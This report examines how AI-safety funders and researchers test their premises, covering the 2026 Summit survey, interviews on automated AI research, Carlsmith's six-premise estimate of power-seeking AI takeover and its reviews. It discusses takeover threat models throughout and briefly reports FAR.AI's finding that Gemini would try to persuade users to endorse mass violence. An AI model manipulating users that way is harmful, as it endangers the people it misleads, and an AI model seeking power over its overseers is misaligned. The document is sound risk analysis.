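The organisers then asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems. The scale ran from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2). The highest average, +0.78, was for *AI-enabled human takeover*, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, for instance by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on this problem. Work on "better futures", which aims to improve the long-term future beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51.

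*Misaligned AI takeover*, in which an AI system with goals its makers did not intend seizes control, averaged −0.14, which is surprising because the field grew up around this threat. Respondents who saw at least even odds of AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards spending less.

This suggests that beliefs about timelines influence decisions about misalignment, though the survey cannot show that they cause the preference. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so a person's timeline is a poor guide to their risk estimate. A funder could test which belief matters by asking each respondent what they would recommend if AGI were certain to arrive ten years later than they expect.

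Respondents relied on several other premises in their written comments. One favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might understand it more easily. Another ranked problems mainly by how neglected they seemed. A third wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, but saw those agencies as a likely source of authoritarian takeover. All three answers concern the same scale, but new evidence about security agencies' work on bioterrorism would affect only the third.

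Respondents could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy (putting pressure on companies), followed by relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. The other 85% may still consider technical research important, since someone who thinks it is the most valuable work in the field but already well funded would not have chosen it.

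### Is talent what the field lacks most?

Some attendees also chose to write memos for the Summit. According to the organisers' summary, they broadly agreed that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety, so extra money would achieve little without more good people to spend it on. The evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the allocation scores, because the organisers identified it as a common theme in the memos and did not report how many attendees agreed.

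It is also unclear what kind of people the field lacks. One survey respondent thought it much more important to attract experienced people who could found and lead organisations than to attract beginners, and complained that most existing fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. If that is right, a funder who responds to the consensus that talent is scarce by paying for another fellowship will not relieve the shortage.

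The essay *The current bottleneck is political will not research* offers a rival diagnosis. It argues that the beliefs of roughly 100 to 1,000 people will decide how much political will there is, and calls for conversations with them. The two diagnoses overlap, since few people can hold those conversations well. But they lead to different grants when a funder must choose between training researchers and briefing officials. The sub-fields that the Summit's respondents chose fit the essay's diagnosis better.

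### The argument over the Summit survey

A reader of the published results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, and had told them to read memos by some of the most central people in that cluster. The organisers then polled them and, the reader said, presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders. AI-enabled human takeover received the highest score after several widely read memos had argued for giving it a higher priority. The reader guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

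An organiser replied that an event about existential risk attracts people with a certain outlook, and accepted that some attendees had answered after reading the agenda and the memos. However, the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start. Attendees' votes soon determined the order, and some highlighted memos did less well than others. Many attendees would also have thought about these questions long before the event. The organiser believed many had answered before reading the memos, but did not have full data.

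The reply weakens the suggestion that the organisers steered the result, but it does little to answer the complaint about outlook. The same selected group voted on the memos, and a popular memo can influence its readers no matter who put it at the top of the list. The organisers could check the memos' effect fairly easily by comparing early respondents with late ones, or by asking each respondent what they had read. If human takeover scored just as high among people who had read none of the memos, the memos could not explain its lead.

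Another reader named five groups that care about existential risk but sit outside the main cluster:

- people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an influential older AI safety organisation,
- campaigners for a pause in AI development,
- academic machine-learning researchers,
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and
- people around the AI company Anthropic.

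An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. The reader who wrote the list cared less about this than about whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the consensus, which is a sensible standard for a consultation meant to find weak premises. The reader also doubted that a gathering of this size could consist of leaders, and thought that averaging over all attendees mixed influential thinkers with people who mostly follow them.

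The reader who had objected to the choice of invitees also found the allocation question ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined the field's budget growing, so they could ask for more of everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. Ten people might all want misalignment's share of the budget to stay the same. If five of them expect the budget to grow and answer "more" (+1), and the other five assume a fixed budget and answer 0, the average is +0.5. A score of −0.14 is close enough to zero that a different mix of readings could have changed its sign.

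The scores can still be compared between problems, because a respondent who took the budget to be growing probably did so for every problem on the list, which would affect all the scores in a similar way. The scores for human takeover and misaligned takeover differ by 0.92, nearly a full step on the scale, which is too large a gap for the wording alone to explain. The people at this event had a real preference for shifting effort towards the risk that humans misuse AI to gain power. It is unclear whether they held that preference before the event or got it from the memos.

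The timelines and risk estimates are less reliable as a picture of expert opinion. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on existential risk from AI, and those who worry mainly about AI's present harms are unlikely to attend such a summit. One commenter compared the results with an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. By the commenter's reading, the middle half of the dates those researchers gave for a 50% chance of full automation ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. The difference cannot all be attributed to who answered, because the 2023 survey was earlier and asked about a more demanding milestone, the automation of all tasks or occupations. Still, the narrow range of dates at the Summit is only weak evidence that the date of AGI is known to within a few years.

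### Interviews about automating AI research

Many plans in AI safety depend on what happens when AI systems can do much of the work of AI researchers. Such systems could help build better successors, which could help build better ones still. If each round is faster than the last, the result would be an *intelligence explosion*. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports what 25 researchers thought of this prospect in August and September 2025.

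The researchers recruited more widely than the Summit did. They invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. Seven participants came from a literature search that included critics of the intelligence explosion, eight from workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten from professional contacts and referrals. When seeking referrals, the researchers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at frontier AI companies (defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

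Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered what automated AI research would look like, how companies would use it, and what risks and remedies the participant saw. The interviewer gave everyone the same definitions when the main terms came up. The definition of AI that automates research was deliberately broad, so that participants would describe the scenario they expected. It covered any system that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. As a result, one participant could be talking about a good coding assistant and another about a laboratory with no human staff.

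The interviewer often asked participants what evidence would change their minds, a question missing from many surveys. Some answers were specific enough that a planner could use them as signposts. One professor named an AI system that could write 10,000 correct lines of code, and a nonprofit researcher suggested a system that could train a medium-sized model with almost no human help.

Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it makes other risks worse because it speeds up every capability. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves this way, although participants expressed doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews.

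#### Company staff and academics

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs, and former company staff were divided. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas beforehand. But affiliation was only a rough guide to people's views, as a professor in the same study saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student.

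Company staff told the interviewer that they had watched AI progress firsthand and had seen earlier objections fail. They also said that academics could lose their funding for talking about such scenarios. Academics attributed their scepticism to decades of unfulfilled promises and a culture that rewards criticism. Sceptics also noted that companies have investors to impress. Some company participants added that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the companies.

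All of these explanations could be partly true, and one round of interviews cannot separate them. Former employees might help, since they have worked inside a company and may have less reason to promote it, but there were only four of them and they disagreed. Field and colleagues conclude that policy discussions should include both groups. That is good advice for funders too, because a panel drawn only from companies might never discuss what could stop progress, while one drawn only from universities might not seriously consider how fast progress could be.

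#### Will outsiders see the most capable models?

The interviews are most relevant to one premise of outside testing, that testers will see a dangerous model before it can do much harm. The hypothetical funder's assumption, as rewritten earlier, was about a warning that reaches a company "before release". But a company that uses a model only to speed up its own research may never release it, in which case there would be no release for the warning to delay.

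Of the 20 participants who took a clear position, half expected companies to keep such models internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, that 17 of the 25 expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, and the paper does not explain the difference. Participants in 12 interviews said that release would help competitors, and in ten they said that computing power used to serve customers is unavailable for research. As reasons to expect release, participants in ten interviews argued that companies need revenue and investment, and in seven that governments might step in.

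Several participants rejected the choice between "internal" and "public". A doctoral student expected companies to train a powerful model, keep it for themselves, and sell cheaper models derived from it. A tester could then examine every product on the market without seeing the most capable model. Even if the funder doubts this forecast, it can ask now whether its testers' agreements with companies cover models in internal use, and seek to change them if they do not.

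Participants also disagreed about *red lines*, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, can stop reflecting the danger it is supposed to represent, while a vague limit is hard to enforce. The abstract reports that almost everyone favoured measures based on transparency, such as mandatory reporting. The results section is more cautious, and names five participants who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. This does not show that researchers reject red lines, since they could want both.

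The counts in this study are approximate. A single researcher developed the themes, and the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, reading one transcript at a time. Field and colleagues did not calculate how often a second human reader would have sorted the answers the same way. With only 25 participants, sorting a few answers differently could noticeably change a percentage, though it would not change the arguments participants made.

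### Earlier consultations, 2023 and 2024

Two older exercises show what people in the field thought when large language models had just become famous. Justen, Base and Li reported a survey for the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, another event connected with effective altruism. The organisers sent it to 54 AI safety experts, of whom 19 replied. They advised readers to treat the results as the views of experts "well-known to experienced CEA employees" (the Centre for Effective Altruism), and noted that respondents had filled it in quickly.

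The survey asked what talent AI safety was "most bottlenecked by". Respondents most wanted information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. Many also called for senior people with recognised expertise, including policymakers who understand the technology. The question presupposes a talent bottleneck, so the answers are evidence of which people seemed scarce, but not of whether people were scarcer than money. Another question asked for complaints about the field, and the answers included both "too much funding" and "not enough time". The organisers did not ask respondents to rate each other's complaints, so either complaint could be one person's view.

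Respondents were split on how urgently to act. About eight favoured a steady pace because opportunities would remain good for five to ten years, while about five saw the next few months as especially valuable for policy, and four or five said the same of the next year or two for the field overall. They disagreed even more about how much of the effective altruism movement's money and talent should go to AI safety, with answers from about 20% to 100%. They were asked to assume a current share of 30%, and two explicitly compared their published answers with that figure, which probably reflects anchoring.

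Euan McLean conducted the 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* and published the results in May 2024. He chose participants for seniority, diversity of opinion and background, and how easily he could reach them. Several participants criticised MIRI, but no one from MIRI was available to be interviewed. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

McLean asked participants what the first human-level AI would look like, defined as AI that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Seven expected something close to existing language models, and four expected something quite different. Seven participants accepted some version of the misaligned AI takeover story, and two explicitly rejected it. These counts are minimums because McLean did not raise every topic with everyone. For example, seven people mentioned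 regulation as a way to prevent disaster and two said they were not enthusiastic about it, but some of the other eight may also favour it.

#### The mistakes they named

McLean also asked what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. This question is an efficient way to find strategic assumptions, since strategic mistakes usually come from acting on a wrong premise. Nine participants thought the field had relied too much on long theoretical arguments with little evidence behind them. Evan Hubinger defended some of the older theoretical work because researchers at the time had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, though he thought experiments had since become the right choice.

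Eight participants called the field too insular, for example because it dismissed people who work on AI ethics or was distant from academia. Six criticised its public communication but disagreed about whether it was too alarming or too timid. Four thought people deferred too much to a few leading figures, and three regretted that the field had long neglected public opinion and government policy. Three thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause in AI development, while one supported a pause.

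Five participants thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern about safety had helped to motivate the founding of all three. Daniel Filan compared this to the three biggest oil companies having been founded by people worried about climate change. This view challenges the assumption that a developer that cares about safety does more good by being careful than harm by adding to the competition. Jamie Bernardi made one point in OpenAI's favour, that the release of ChatGPT had familiarised the world with AI and drawn policymakers' attention to it. Neither argument includes a measurement of the good and the harm, so a funder deciding whether to support a new "safe" company would still have to guess which is larger.

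### What had changed by 2026?

The most visible change is a move from technical solutions towards institutions. In McLean's interviews, the most popular research direction was *mechanistic interpretability*, which examines a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. By February 2026, advocacy and policy led the Summit's list and technical safety research was near the bottom. Concern about people using AI to concentrate power had also become more prominent. Among McLean's interviewees, Nora Belrose was the main one to put the concentration of wealth and power ahead of a takeover by AI.

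The questions behind these answers were different, however.

| Consultation | What the organisers asked about priorities | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Forum survey (Justen and colleagues) | Which groups should AI safety outreach try harder to reach? | Information security experts, machine-learning academics, promising doctoral students |
| Interviews of 2023–2024 (*Big Picture AI Safety*) | Which research direction or other activity will reduce existential risk the most? | Mechanistic interpretability, testing models from the outside, governance research |
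| 2026 Summit survey | Which sub-fields most need significantly more resources? | Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy |

The same person could consistently have told McLean that interpretability would reduce risk the most and later told the Summit's organisers that advocacy needed more money, because interpretability had received plenty in the meantime. The samples also differ, and none of the organisers asked the same people the same question in two different years. The apparent change could therefore come from people changing their minds, funders filling old gaps, or different invitees. There is some reason to think that minds did change, since a few of McLean's participants called the neglect of policy a mistake, and that neglect is hard to find in the Summit's priorities. But complaints about insularity were as strong in 2026 as in 2023.

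These consultations are most informative where the participants disagree. If organisers choose people because they take existential risk seriously, their agreement that the risk is serious is weak evidence, since they would probably agree even if it were tiny. Disagreement is harder to attribute to selection, because it appears despite the participants' similar outlook. Opinion at the Summit on misalignment work divided by timelines, and the researchers interviewed disagreed about whether powerful models will stay inside companies, though neither exercise shows which side is right.

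The premises that participants share need a check from outside the group. To test the claim about talent, a funder could count the strong proposals that went unfunded in the past year and the jobs that stayed vacant because no suitable person applied. To test the premise that testers will see dangerous models in time, it could ask each company when it began using its recent models internally and compare those dates with when outside testers received them.

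## How do funders test the premises behind their grants?

A grant depends on premises about a danger and about the work it funds. The danger must be real and arrive late enough for the work to matter. The work must reduce the danger, the grantees must be able to do it, and nobody else should have been about to pay for it. The invented funder could be right that companies will build dangerous models and still waste its grant if a government institute was already planning the same tests.

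A funder can test its premises by phoning an expert it trusts. The call takes an hour and may stop a bad grant the same day, but funders tend to call people they already know, and the conversation seldom leaves a record others can check. A commissioned survey reaches more people, invited reviewers can examine one argument in detail, and a prize may attract an objection from someone the funder has never heard of. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has tried all three since 2021, and the reviews left the fullest public record.

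### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Much spending on AI safety assumes that AI systems might take power from humanity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke that assumption into six premises and gave a credence for each. He worked at Open Philanthropy and wrote the report for its Worldview Investigations project, but he said in his announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that the views were his own and not the institution's.

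The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what it would gain from power over people. Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
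2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
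6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each credence assumes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. His 40% for the third premise reflects that uncertainty. For the fourth, he expected smaller failures to give warning first and thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, but he was pessimistic about international coordination. The fifth premise requires a large further step, since $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

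Carlsmith asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. When he put low and high values into all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also noted that the friends and colleagues he discussed AI risk with most were heavily selected for being worried about it.

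In May 2022, Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5% to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new probabilities for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which ones he revised. Raising either of the two 40% premises to 80% would have been enough. A funder who had based a budget on the first estimate would want to know which premise had changed, because a higher probability for the third favours research on building safe systems, while a higher probability for the fifth favours preparing to contain unsafe ones.

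### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft of Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of these reviews, some with his replies. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in that form, so the public record of this unusually open exercise is incomplete.

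The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of MIRI). Seven reviewers were below Carlsmith's original 5% and five were above it, and the two middle answers were 2% and 3.5%. The table shows four of the reviewers alongside Carlsmith and the superforecasters who later answered the same questions.

| | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
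|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters (medians, 2023) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

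Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, but he thought very costly failures were almost certain if people did build them and they were hard to align. The engineer was confident that people would build them, but expected warnings and corrections to prevent the worst failures. If new evidence convinced both of them that APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070, Wallace's total would rise from about 2% to 17%, assuming his other answers stayed the same, while the engineer's would hardly change. A funder who had recorded only their totals would have concluded that they agreed.

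The written objections also exposed premises that Carlsmith had not listed. Thorstad and another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, questioned the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that agents with very different goals would mostly want power, because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend heavily on it. Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people voluntarily hand power to AI systems. Neel Nanda suggested adding a premise about warning signs, since several of the other premises depend on whether people notice such signs and respond.

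Thorstad (2026) makes the first of these objections again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which examines the leading defences of the thesis and argues that none establishes a version strong enough for the argument about power-seeking. The paper is not a second, independent opinion, because the same critic raised the point in the 2021 reviews. But a funder who read those reviews would have learned five years earlier that part of its case needed a better defence.

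### The same premises, put to superforecasters

*Superforecasters* are generalist forecasters chosen for their record of accurate predictions. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 of them to review Carlsmith's report. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) that the forecasters first answered alone. They then worked as a team on a platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters added their own judgements. Everyone could update once more in May 2023, and the medians in the table use each person's last forecast.

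The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had, and the last three much lower ones. Together, their medians imply that people will probably build powerful systems that are hard to align, but will very probably keep control of them. The overall estimates of 5% and 1% hide this pattern. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, but someone who saw only the totals might guess that they thought it was far off.

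Definitions mattered here too. In a second set of questions, the superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half the probability they gave APS systems. Both answers could be right because the two thresholds differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

He lowered his own estimate only somewhat. He had read the forecasters' arguments and found few of them persuasive, and he did not know how far to trust the numbers alone on events so distant. He had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. The sixth premise seemed to him mostly a question of ethics, where a record of accurate forecasts gives little reason to defer. But he argued that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried, since higher numbers would have made him more worried.

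A funder can apply that last argument before commissioning any work by writing down how much each possible result would change its view. If no result would change it, the money is better spent elsewhere. Carlsmith had not made such a forecast, but he thought he would have expected the superforecasters to give a lower estimate than his. Their answer was therefore less surprising, and he had less reason to change his own.

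### Which premise is worth asking about?

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the premises, so changing one changes the total in the same proportion. Raising the third from 40% to 70% multiplies the total by 1.75, from about 5% to 9%. Raising the fifth by the same amount as well brings it to about 16%. Complete certainty about the sixth premise, which Carlsmith already put at 95%, would raise the original total only from 5.1% to 5.4%.

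Consultation is therefore most useful for the premise with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest defensible values. A premise that could be anywhere from 5% to 20% can change the total fourfold, while one that could be anywhere from 70% to 95% can change it by only about a third, even though the second range covers more percentage points.

Of the superforecasters' medians, the one for disempowerment would have changed Carlsmith's total the most. If he had adopted their median for only the third premise and kept his other five credences, his total would have been 7.4%. Doing the same for only the fourth premise gives 2.0%, and for only the sixth, 2.2%. Adopting only their 5% for disempowerment gives 0.6%. A funder trying to understand the disagreement should therefore start by asking whether and how a trillion-dollar failure would become a permanent loss of control. Estimates for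 the sixth premise also vary fairly widely, but consulting more forecasters is unlikely to narrow that range if the dispute is about values.

A wide range of estimates matters only if different values would lead to different grants. Suppose that a funder will pay for a research programme if it removes at least 0.03 percentage points of risk. If the programme would remove one-hundredth of whatever risk exists, it qualifies whether the total risk is 5% or 9%, so settling the third premise would not change the decision. But nobody knows the true share, and if it could be anywhere from a thousandth to a fiftieth, a twentyfold range, the funder should investigate the programme's effect before the size of the risk. Carlsmith deliberately did not address which measures would reduce the risk, so his reviewers tested only his account of the risk itself, while a grantmaker also needs to know how much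 a programme would reduce it.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares attributed much of Carlsmith's low total to the form of the argument. Soares pointed out that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they put each step near 50%. With *n* steps, that habit pushes the answer towards 1 in 2*ⁿ*. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the results for six steps (1 in 64, or about 1.6%) and three steps (1 in 8, or 12.5%).

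The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this error some years earlier. His essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses an article by the forecaster Nate Silver that divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that Silver probably judged the later stages with his original picture of Trump in mind. A Trump who had survived the early stages would have been a stronger candidate than the one Silver first pictured.

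Suppose that two premises both depend on whether governments respond badly to AI, which has a 50% chance. If governments respond badly, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if they respond well, each has a 10% chance. Each premise alone then has a probability of 50%. Multiplying these as if the premises were unrelated gives 25%, but the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 41%. Once the first premise has come true, the second should get 82%, though this may feel overconfident to the person estimating it.

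Carlsmith's reviewers show some sign of the bias. Soares first used a version of the argument with three premises and got 77%. When he quickly filled in the version with six, he got 69%. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, well below the 65% he gave as his overall view. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, while their median answer to the overall question was 1%. That last comparison is looser, since the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products even if each forecaster is consistent. Some of the difference may also come from routes to catastrophe that bypass one of the six premises. Carlsmith had said such routes were possible and would have added a percentage point or two for them.

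Carlsmith replied that some conclusions do need many things to go wrong. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it makes sense to break the prediction into steps and multiply their probabilities. Merging steps can also mislead, because it hides how much has to happen. The steps should match the real points of uncertainty. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted he had grown used to thinking about six.

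Soares wanted Carlsmith to reverse the argument and consider what survival would require. One could argue that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and alert to the danger. With illustrative credences of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Assigning moderate probabilities to each condition, which had made catastrophe look unlikely, now makes it look likely. Carlsmith objected that survival does not strictly require all three conditions. Humanity would survive in some scenarios with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

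Both objections are sound, so a funder has reason to ask for the estimate in more than one form. Each reviewer can give the probability of each premise, the overall probability, and the conditions under which things go well. If the answers conflict, the reviewer can explain which one to drop. Good Judgment did part of this by asking the superforecasters whether the probability they got by multiplying the premises differed from their direct estimate, and in which direction.

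### A survey about what to fund

A funder that knows a danger is serious still has to decide what to fund. Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities, a think tank, to ask people about that decision more directly. In October and November 2022, its researchers sent the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance from a long-term perspective. They received 107 responses (47%).

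The researchers asked respondents for their *theory of victory*, the main high-level plan by which humanity could plausibly manage advanced AI and get good results that last. They then asked how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 *intermediate goals*. These goals are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. The researchers' examples from global health are cheaper malaria vaccines and better literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. Respondents could also suggest missing goals, and they estimated existential risk and when transformative AI would arrive.

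This design suits a funder's decisions much better than a single probability of catastrophe. By comparing each respondent's theory of victory with the goals that person wants funded, a funder can see which goals are popular under several rival theories and which make sense under only one. Goals that are popular under several theories are safer to support when nobody knows which theory is right. However, a goal's popularity doesn't show that anyone can achieve it, and some respondents may have hoped for grants from the funder that commissioned the survey.

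Rethink Priorities shares a summary of the results with people who request access and agree to its rules for sharing the information further. It expected to approve every request. The restriction may have made respondents more candid, but critics cannot quote the results freely when publicly disputing a grant.

The survey also became dated quickly. A member of the team later commented under Rethink Priorities' announcement that the researchers had finished before ChatGPT and other events opened new opportunities in policy, so readers might notice odd omissions. The team member still thought it was useful as an overview, and two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. Its inclusion there has a drawback, since newcomers may take a list of goals from late 2022 as a description of what the field needs now.

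### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its fundamental assumptions about the future of AI. Entrants could also win by informing a separate panel of superforecasters, whom Good Judgment would choose. This was a useful safeguard, because a good argument could win even if it did not convince the Fund's own staff. But FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Fund's team resigned while the contest was still open. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Fund, added a note to the announcement warning entrants that the Fund would very probably never pay the prizes. The contest therefore did not show whether large prizes produce better objections.

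Open Philanthropy took up the idea with much smaller prizes. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, explained that the organisation wanted to test its arguments about AI continually. It launched the contest in March 2023, and Open Philanthropy asked for essays on one of two questions:

- What is the probability that AGI arrives by 1 January 2043?
- If AGI arrives by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

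Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. Its contest received 135 entries. The six winners shared $225,000, with two receiving $50,000 each, two $37,500 each and two $25,000 each.

The judges looked for considerations that changed or clarified their beliefs about either question. They did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and rewarded some for clearly explaining a view the judges rejected. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* also acknowledges that another panel might have picked different winners. These rules are sensible for collecting objections, but they make the list of winners a poor guide to which side has better evidence.

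In the discussion of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Jason Schukraft told a reader that Open Philanthropy had no single view for the contest to change. He also would not conclude that the winning entries had moved the views of the staff who judged it "a ton". Because the contest rewarded the best challenges to the judges' outlook, he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were.

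A separate $75,000 prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its account of a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated the probability of various extinction events. In a later essay, Berger and Oehlsen call this the contest's top prize and write that the paper "strongly challenged our thinking at the time". They do not say what changed as a result. Neither they nor Schukraft give estimates from before and after the contest, which the organisers could have collected by asking each judge for two numbers at the start and again at the end.

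A prize also works better for premises that outsiders can research from public sources, such as when AGI will arrive. Both of Open Philanthropy's questions were of this kind. An outsider could hardly find out whether a particular grantee's tests would change a company's decision, because the relevant facts are in private emails and contracts.

### How funders describe their practice now

Berger and Oehlsen (2025) write that Open Philanthropy tests ideas partly by funding them. It would try different theories of how its money could help, adapt as it learned, and support people who disagreed with it and with each other. They mention two studies of whether language models make biological attacks easier. One found that the models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk. Open Philanthropy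 had funded the groups behind both studies.

Paying for both studies was probably a better test than asking more experts about the danger, because others can examine how each study might be wrong. The results do not directly contradict each other, since the researchers studied somewhat different conditions. A funder would need a third study that compares both teams' conditions side by side to find out which difference matters. The essay also does not name a result that would lead Open Philanthropy to drop one of its main lines of work, which makes it hard to tell whether Open Philanthropy is adapting its strategy or only adding to it.

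Other funders publish the premises behind particular grants. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that five grants, worth a little over $1.1 million in total, are meant to address two gaps. The first is that regulators have authority over the most advanced models but lack the means to test them properly. The second is that the institutions that would use the tests are fragile. Three grants pay for or organise testing. The other two, to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and Future Matters in Berlin, pay for public communication and for coordination among about 130 organisations.

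One of the grants bears on the premise that companies act on test results. The nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when made directly. Founders Pledge, which has since given FAR.AI $500,000, reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Google could fix the problem without giving up much. The case therefore supports the claim that companies respond to outside warnings when the fix requires little sacrifice, but it provides little evidence about whether one would hold back a profitable model.

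The political premises look less secure. Founders Pledge treats it as settled that sufficiently capable models will force governments to respond, whatever their politics, and cites a June 2026 American executive order on testing models before release. Yet it funds the London centre because political support for Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened and a government could quickly dismantle the institute. The two claims are compatible if governments respond to each new alarm and lose interest in between. In that case, the money should go to whatever protects institutions when interest is low. People who have worked in the relevant ministries could say whether polling and newspaper coverage do that.

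### Does making grants test a strategy?

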